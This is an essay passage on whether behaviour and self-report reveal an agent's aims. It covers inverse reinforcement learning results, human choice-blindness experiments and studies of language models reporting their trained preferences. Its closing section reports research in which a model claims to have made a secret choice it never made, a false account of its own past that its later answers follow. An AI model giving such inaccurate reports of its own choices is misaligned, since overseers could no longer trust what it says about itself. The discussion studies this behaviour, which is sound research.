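*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) showed how much one can infer after making some assumptions. Its program allows an agent to have false beliefs and to give in to temptation. It represents temptation by dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Such an agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because it values tomorrow's $110 at only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to it now. When the thirtieth day comes, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

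In one example, Alice sets out along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop, so the program infers that either she chooses very erratically or she preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, who does foresee it, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

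The program starts with a range of possible agents that differ in their desires, beliefs, randomness and susceptibility to temptation. It then calculates how probable each one is, given the observed behaviour. In one test, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a version that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

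Evans and colleagues compared the program with people in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested it preferred the café. When these people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, they gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
- Another 71 people, who knew nothing about the agent's preferences or beliefs, wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds were the same three that the program ranked highest. False beliefs and simple preferences were more common than temptation.
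- Fifty people saw the agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of these, 54% thought it preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

The last result is close to the program's 59%, but it is also compatible with an even split. The experiments test only whether the program agrees with people. Alice was not a real person, so nobody could check whether the program or the people were right about her preference. The researchers call for other ways of judging such programs.

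*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that can plan only a few steps ahead, occasionally perform an action they didn't intend, and sometimes confuse their goal with a similar one. In the first experiment, an agent in a maze tries to reach one of three gems, using keys that each open only one door. In one case it unlocks the first door on the way to a red gem without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. People saw that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they knew it could no longer get there. The researchers' program gave the same answer. A standard program, which allowed only for random errors in action, gave more weight to the yellow gem because the agent could still reach that one.

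In the second experiment, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. It spells "paer" and later corrects it to "pear". People guessed "pear" as soon as they saw the misspelling. The standard program favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". After excluding a few people who did badly, the first experiment had 18 participants and the second had 27. The full program's guesses correlated with people's average guesses at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, though the researchers had chosen the program's settings to fit those guesses. On some types of mistake, simpler programs did slightly better.

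This is good evidence that people look past mistakes when they work out what someone is doing. They didn't need to identify the mistake, since they correctly described mistaken actions only 20% of the time. But the participants already knew that the goal was one of five English words. If "paer" had been on the list, an agent that stacked those letters might have been spelling it correctly. Biko's case is harder because nobody gave us a list that includes "prime" and leaves out "prime or 91".

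In both studies, the researchers had also excluded the planners that cause the problem. Their agents are forgetful, tempted or clumsy, but they all tend to pursue what they want. The program could not infer from any amount of evidence that an agent reliably seeks what it wants least, because the researchers had not included that possibility.

### Later results

Mathematicians and economists have since worked out more exactly how much we can infer under different assumptions. Even perfect rationality leaves some ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if we assume that an agent follows a standard model of nearly optimal choice, its behaviour settles its rewards only up to a "potential". A potential, Φ, gives each state a number that the agent gains on arriving there and loses on leaving. If s is the present state, s′ the next one and β the weight the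 agent gives to the future, the new reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected Φ(s′)) − Φ(s).

Someone who enjoys arriving at the office and dislikes leaving it may behave exactly like someone who feels nothing about either. Researchers usually remove this ambiguity by fixing something in advance, such as the reward for one option in each state. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare how economists and computer scientists deal with the problem, and count it among the basic difficulties that both fields share.

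The method can still be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a model that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. It is obviously reasonable to assume that drivers mostly want to reach their destination and mostly go about it sensibly. That assumption is less helpful for understanding people whose conduct is puzzling.

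We can learn about an agent's aims from its errors only if we assume that the errors follow a pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants. If we assume only that its average shortfall shrinks over time, then in general we can learn only which action it likes best in each state. If we assume that it makes serious errors less often than minor ones, according to a precise mathematical rule, we can also estimate how much it values the other options. But to follow that rule, an agent would have to know the exact value of every option, which people don't know.

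*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes instead that agents make errors because attention takes effort. One can test whether an agent fits this description by comparing its behaviour in several environments. If it does, one can narrow down its aim and how much effort attention takes, but many combinations may remain possible. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour also only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about how the world works.

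We could also try to learn about planners from agents whose aims we already know, and then apply what we learn to other agents. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this approach, and accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's point that behaviour alone isn't enough. The approach seems promising where we can give people a task and watch how they go wrong. But we have to assume that they adopted the aim we gave them, and that they make similar mistakes when pursuing aims of their own. The second assumption may well be false for something like Biko's idea of a correct heap, which no experimenter could have given him.

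The most recent attempt, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), studies language models in three games where a model's own payoff can conflict with other players' payoffs, equality or the environment. Its method estimates how much weight a model gives each of these, along with how far ahead it plans, how consistently it chooses and how often it merely repeats its last move. Estimating all of this together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and what the researchers learned from one game helped to predict play in the others.

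Testing a description in a new game is better than checking its fit with old data, because a list of past moves would be no use in one. This gives us a reason to prefer descriptions that carry over between situations, but reversing both the preferences and the planner produces a description that carries over just as well. The later results don't overturn the theorem. They show how much we can infer from each assumption about the planner, but we still have to choose the assumption.

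### Assuming that agents are reasonable

One response is to add assumptions about what a reasonable agent would want and do. This suits Lewis and Williams best, because charity already rules out describing anyone as unfailingly doing what he most wants to avoid. On their view, these assumptions are part of what settles an agent's aim, not guesses about a hidden fact, so the anti-greedy description of Biko was never a serious candidate.

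*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds that people's values support one another, so we can infer some of them from others. If a woman saves for a house near a good school, we can guess that she cares about her children's education and would also want them to have good teachers. Biko's love of heaps of 23 and 29 is similar evidence that he aims at primes, if he valued those heaps because nobody could divide them.

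This response works well against the degenerate pairs but less well against sensible rivals. Savage and Allais were both reasonable, yet they disagreed about whether Savage's first choices were a mistake. Any assumption that settled the question would have to side with one of them.

### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which an agent's aim can't be inferred from one choice but can be inferred from her inner workings. A woman playing poker has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent is betting very confidently, and she calls rather than folding. Her call is consistent with two aims that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he is so confident.

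We might be able to tell her aim from a mistake if we could read the procedure she is following. One possible procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from how he is behaving and calls if it is below one half. We might also watch her when she knows his cards, but then we would have to assume that she goes after what she wants when she has the facts.

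Functionalists will welcome this response, since they think the inner procedure settles what she wants. But the example is easy partly because the procedure comes with labels, such as one for the chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we would have to work out what the parts of a brain stand for, since they aren't labelled. When Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, Armstrong guessed that it wouldn't unless we also had a way to infer beliefs and preferences from it. Ku's procedure is meant to do this, and it relies on charity as well as on causes. So looking inside reduces the number of assumptions we need, but probably doesn't eliminate them.

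### Accepting that there is no single fact

The third response is that when several descriptions fit equally well, there is nothing more to know. Dennett's view leads to this response if the descriptions predict equally well. One form of the choice view does too, since a theorist who treats preferences as summaries of choices needn't think that her summary is the only correct one.

Applying this to every compatible pair would have the absurd result that there is no fact about whether the man on the bus wanted to see his friend or to avoid him. A more moderate version first excludes the descriptions that make no sense of an agent, then accepts that the remaining ones may be tied, as Lewis thought they might be for the compulsive thief. The descriptions of Biko might also be tied if a fondness for 91 always overrode his general idea of equal rows. There would then be no definite answer to whether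 he made a mistake, although he would definitely not have been aiming at heaps of 90.

### From what we can infer to what is so

The theorem shows that for each aim there is some planner, in the mathematical sense, that fits the behaviour. It doesn't show that an agent with that aim and that planner is possible, so it leaves open whether behaviour settles aims. Smith could reply that to want something just is to be disposed to bring it about, given one's beliefs, so nobody could want prime heaps and have the anti-greedy planner. A theory of this kind adds a rule for getting from behaviour to aims. Such rules are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that fitting the behaviour can't be what justifies one rule over another.

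This is still a problem for dispositional accounts. Blackburn hoped to find Biko's standard in what he would do after seeing seven rows of thirteen. In the theorem's terms, the policy covers that situation too. If Biko would scatter the heap, we can say either that he would be correcting a mistake or that he wanted to keep heaps of 91 only until somebody arranged them in rows. The first description is much more natural, but preferring it means treating some changes in behaviour as corrections, which is an assumption about his planner.

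The theorem also doesn't show that there is no fact about what Biko wanted. If all we know about a rectangle is that its area is 12 square metres, it might measure 3 by 4 metres or 2 by 6, but it still has definite sides that we could measure. By contrast, if someone asks which of two equal partners contributed the "first" half of a joint fund, there may be no answer. The theorem applies equally to both kinds of case. A functionalist thinks that Biko is like the rectangle, and that something in his mind settles what his behaviour leaves open. Someone who accepts indeterminacy thinks that he may be more like the fund. Both could accept every step of the proof.

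## What experiments show when report and choice disagree

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, an agent's words count as part of its behaviour, so the theorem still applies if we ask Biko what he wanted. Most people would ask him anyway, because they assume that what someone says about his aims is better evidence of them than most of what he does. Psychologists have tested this assumption with experiments in which they know something about the choice that the chooser doesn't.

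### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly. A similar survey of 378 people, using four different nightgowns, also found that people favoured the garment on the right.

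In another of their studies, 152 students read a passage from a novel by John Updike. Some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing what went on in their own minds. These explanations are right when the plausible cause is also the real one.

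Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge these studies' weaknesses. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied that position influenced them because they didn't want to look silly, and some may have been right that another factor mattered more to them. The studies also don't show that people could never report such causes accurately, for instance if someone coached them or interrupted them mid-decision.

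The shoppers were wrong about what made one pair of stockings seem best, but nothing in the results suggests that they were wrong about their aim, which was to pick the best pair, as the interviewer had asked. On the strict choice view, they had revealed a preference for stockings on the right, but position seems to have influenced their choice without being part of what they wanted. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to sceptics about introspection, arguing that they confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that we could introspect only the process.

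Some of the earlier research that Nisbett and Wilson review comes closer to people's motives. In one experiment, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to sounds they believed were their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but thought they were noise. Yet they didn't report any less fear of snakes. If the sounds had reduced their fear, they were apparently unaware of it. But they presumably still knew whether they were trying to touch the snake, so even this is an error about how strongly fear moved them, not about what they were trying to do.

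### Swapped photographs

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but it can't show that any particular shopper would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody had a research programme continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. As a remedy, they offered their own method, which uses a conjuring trick to catch individuals explaining choices they never made.

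The first of these experiments is in Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. It worked like this:

1. The experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one he or she found more attractive.
2. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials a hidden second card meant that the participant got the woman he or she had rejected.
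3. The participant picked up the photograph and explained the choice.

Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of pictures, three of which involved a swap. They noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and the figure was no more than 26% even when it included every swap they claimed afterwards to have noticed. People did no better when the two women looked very different, but did somewhat better when they had unlimited time to choose. Their explanations of swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as their explanations of real ones. Some praised a feature that only the rejected woman had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

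The result has held up well. The same team repeated the experiment with 80 people, who detected 27.5% of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extended the method to investments and pensions, and other researchers have used it with food and eyewitness testimony.

It is less clear how much this counts against what people say about their aims. Suppose Anscombe's shopper buys butter, someone replaces it with margarine on his way home, and he then explains why he wanted margarine. He is wrong about what he wanted in the shop, but he wasn't wrong when he wrote "butter" on his list. Philosophers who defend first-person authority mostly claim it for what people want now. Johansson's participants were describing a choice they had just made, with misleading evidence in their hands. They had also been trying to pick the more attractive woman, and the swap gives no reason to think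 they were mistaken about that.

After this experiment, contentment with an outcome looks like a much less reliable sign of what someone wanted beforehand. People often looked at something they had rejected a few seconds earlier and explained why it was just what they had wanted. So Biko's praise for his heap of 91 is weak evidence that it met the standard he had in mind when he started building.

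Carruthers draws the stronger conclusion from studies of this kind that we always learn our attitudes by interpreting ourselves. As Peters (2017) explains, he points out that people who make up attitudes for themselves don't notice, and it seems to them that they simply know what they think. The same impression therefore can't show that the rest of us know our attitudes without interpreting ourselves. This is a good argument against relying on the impression, but it doesn't show that we always interpret ourselves, because the impression could be wrong in some cases and right in others.

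### Describing the choice first

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the experiment with the photographs from Johansson's second version. Each participant again faced three swaps. In two, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice, as before. In the third, the experimenter put the photograph face down and first interviewed the participant about how they had chosen.

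In this kind of interview, the interviewer asks what the person saw, heard and felt at the moment the choice began. If the person starts to justify the choice or talk in general terms, the interviewer leads him back to that moment. Signs that he is reliving it include slower speech and eyes that drift away from the interviewer. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview, while the results without one were similar to Johansson's.

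Petitmengin and colleagues accept that we are usually unaware of how we decide, but conclude that we can become aware of it with the right help. Their results show that people who miss a swap may still retain some trace of their original choice. But recognising that a photograph is the wrong one requires only remembering the right one. Spending several minutes recalling a face, before seeing any misleading picture, might well fix it in memory even if everything the person said about his reasons was invented. To show that the interviews reveal how people choose, researchers would have to check the descriptions against other evidence.

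*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* also suggests that the original choice survives. People gave sympathy ratings and then faced altered versions of them. The vast majority could still give ratings consistent with their original ones, and those who had missed the alteration were as consistent as those who had noticed it. But in *Self-delivered misinformation*, most of the people who accepted altered answers later shifted their recollections towards them. How much of the original survives seems to depend on what people are remembering and how the experimenter questions them.

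### Arguing for the opposite view

Few people have much at stake in choosing between two photographs of strangers, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

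The statements on the first page were on a slip of paper that came off when the participant turned the page. Underneath were the same statements, but some had the opposite meaning, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", for example. The participant's ratings did not change. The experimenter then asked the participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which now expressed the opposite of the participant's original opinion.

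Participants accepted slightly more than half of these reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Independent raters, who didn't know which answers had changed, read transcripts of participants defending the answers. The raters agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants corrected reversals of strong opinions more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than the rest.

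This bears more directly on aims, because people's moral opinions help determine what they think is worth pursuing. Hall and colleagues consider the view that an opinion isn't real if the person who holds it will defend the opposite a moment later. They are reluctant to accept this, because it would mean that half of the participants had no real opinions about issues that were constantly in the news. They also consider whether the questionnaire failed to capture people's true views, but it was much like any other questionnaire.

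People may also have trusted the page more than their memory. It is very hard to believe that a survey has rewritten itself, so a participant who sees her own mark beside a statement has good evidence that she agreed with it. *Depolarizing American voters* offers this kind of explanation for why American voters corrected only 12% of the alterations when the researchers used a conjuring trick on paper, but 41% in a second experiment with a less magical procedure. People may correct more answers when they can easily imagine that something has gone wrong with the form. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only a suggestion. If it is right, people do sometimes infer their own opinions from evidence, as Carruthers thinks, but perhaps mainly when the evidence looks much better than it is.

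### Whether the altered answer lasts

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked whether people keep opinions they have accepted by mistake. Students at Lund University in Sweden marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each student, but the tablet had moved two of these answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the students only read out their answers, while the others also gave reasons. All of them could change an answer. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

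The analysis covered 140 students, who accepted 52% of the altered answers. The table shows how often a student's later rating was on the opposite side of the scale from the original one:

| What happened to the answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet altered it and the student accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| The tablet altered it and the student corrected it | 10% | 10% |
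| The tablet left it alone | 11% | 12% |

Students who had given reasons for an accepted answer moved about 10 points further towards it than those who had only read it out. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

The 41% probably overstates the effect of the trick. Students were most likely to correct an altered answer when their original opinion was both extreme and confident, so the altered answers they accepted often concerned weaker opinions, which might have been easier to shift anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, and the unaltered ones, because the tablet chose at random which answers to alter. On this comparison, the trick moved opinions by about 13 points within minutes but by only about 5 points after a week. Giving reasons made no significant difference here either.

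Other attempts have had mixed results. Strandberg and colleagues mention a study with faces in which the effect had disappeared after a week. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, although an earlier study in Sweden had found one. People were also less confident in the altered answers than in their own. A false report can therefore change what someone thinks, but the change is often small or temporary.

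When the new preference does last, a report that began as a mistake can become true. Strandberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people later became more likely to choose the option they wrongly believed they had chosen before. For example, a man who prefers one tea might accept that he picked another, explain what he likes about it and buy it from then on. He was wrong about his original choice, but he may now want the second tea, partly because he explained its appeal. Moran could say that the man made up his mind while giving his reasons.

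This still doesn't show that his words settled what he wanted. A doctor who tells a patient that she will sleep badly may keep her awake by saying so, but the prediction could have turned out false. Likewise, the man's explanation might have left his taste in tea unchanged, as many of the students' explanations apparently did. If he had gone home and made his usual tea, we would say either that his explanation had been false throughout or that he had briefly changed his mind, and the experiments don't establish which description is correct.

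Experiments give us a reason to doubt what people say they wanted in the past. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had written freely tended to shift towards the view they had defended. When Bem and McConnell asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and seemed unaware of any change. For the same reason, Savage's word that he had only corrected an error is weak evidence that he already preferred Gamble 3.

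### Preferences that researchers chose in advance

Researchers rarely know what produced a person's choice, but they can train a disposition into a language model and then ask the model about it. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. Each model chose on behalf of imaginary characters. For each character, the researchers picked five random numbers between −100 and 100 to represent how much the character cared about five features of the options. They then trained the models on thousands of choices that followed from these numbers, without showing the models the numbers themselves.

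New choices confirmed that the models had learned the preferences. The weights behind these choices correlated with the random numbers at 0.84 in one model and 0.87 in the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each feature, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training in giving such reports made them more accurate, even for preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. For guesses such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

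Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's correct reports were lucky guesses about what would plausibly have influenced them. This design removes that doubt, which affects most human studies, because nobody could guess random numbers from common sense. Models without the training gave reports that were almost unrelated to the numbers, so the trained models must have been drawing on something they had acquired in training.

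The models' reports might not have been based on the process that produced their choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training could have given a model both a disposition to choose in a certain way and a separate stored fact about that disposition. The model could then report the fact correctly without monitoring its choices, much as someone can know that he snores because his wife has told him.

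Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that long training on a decision task could lead a model to report its learned preferences accurately, without any training in reporting them. They also estimated which parts of the network contributed to its choices and which contributed to its reports. The two sets of parts were more alike in models that reported accurately than in models that didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that the reports come from a separate store of facts, though only for the restricted task in this study.

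Even a perfect report of a disposition would not settle what a model was aiming at. Stampe's tennis player could accurately report that he tends to double-fault whenever he thinks about it, without wanting to double-fault. A model that favours a cereal on Jean Valjean's behalf may be disposed to choose it only because it believes he likes it. Suppose we trained a model to choose large flats over small ones. It might be aiming at large flats, or at answers that fit the character it is playing, or it might, like Quinn's radio man, have only a habit of choosing as it does. All three could lead to the same choices in the tests, and "I give a lot of weight to size" would be an accurate report in each case.

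The same limit applies to *Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier study in which models learned to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. An agent can predict what it will do without knowing what it will be trying to achieve.

### Stated and revealed preferences in language models

Other researchers compare preferences that models already have. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which are the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences, which are the patterns in its decisions about detailed situations. Several studies have found that the two differ.

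*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the gap between models' stated preferences and their choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. Most researchers make the model pick one of two answers, which hides the difference between a strong preference and none. When models could answer neutrally to general questions, the weak comparisons dropped out, and the remaining stated preferences agreed much better with forced choices in particular situations. When models could also answer neutrally in the particular situations, many kept answering "depends" or "equal preference", and the agreement fell to around zero or below.

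A model that answers "depends" may have no settled ranking for its choices to contradict, so the second result doesn't establish that the models fail to act on what they say they value. Bernheim and Rangel allowed for such gaps in human preferences, and a method that forces an answer will record a preference even where none exists.

When a model makes a decision about an imaginary situation, nothing happens as a result, so the decision is still only an answer to a question. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made the choices more like real ones by requiring twenty models from ten companies to carry out the tasks they picked. Given a long and a short version of the same task, the models chose the short one more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They also favoured questions that were well written or showed distress.

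The study uses "preference" only for a disposition to choose one thing over another, so its results don't show that the models want to avoid boredom or to comfort people. A model might pick the short version of a tedious task because it has learned to write as people do, and people dislike tedium, or because it judges that nobody would want to read the long version. Having to do the work gives the choice a consequence, but we can't tell from this whether the consequence mattered to the model.

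### A secret choice that nobody had made

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a case in which there was no earlier choice for a report to match. Researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When they later asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have already chosen option 3 in one run and option 8 in another.

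The model could stick to a secret choice when the text contained one. When the researchers wrote a choice into the text and labelled it secret, the model gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability. Without such a choice, the model named an option it had not already chosen. After it named an option, its later preferences followed that option about 99% of the time, and so did its explanations.

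Johansson's participants had pointed to a face before anyone asked them about it, so they had an actual choice to misreport. The model, by contrast, had made no choice before it first named an option. Its answer, "I chose 3", was therefore false as a statement about the past, but it created a preference that the model went on to follow.
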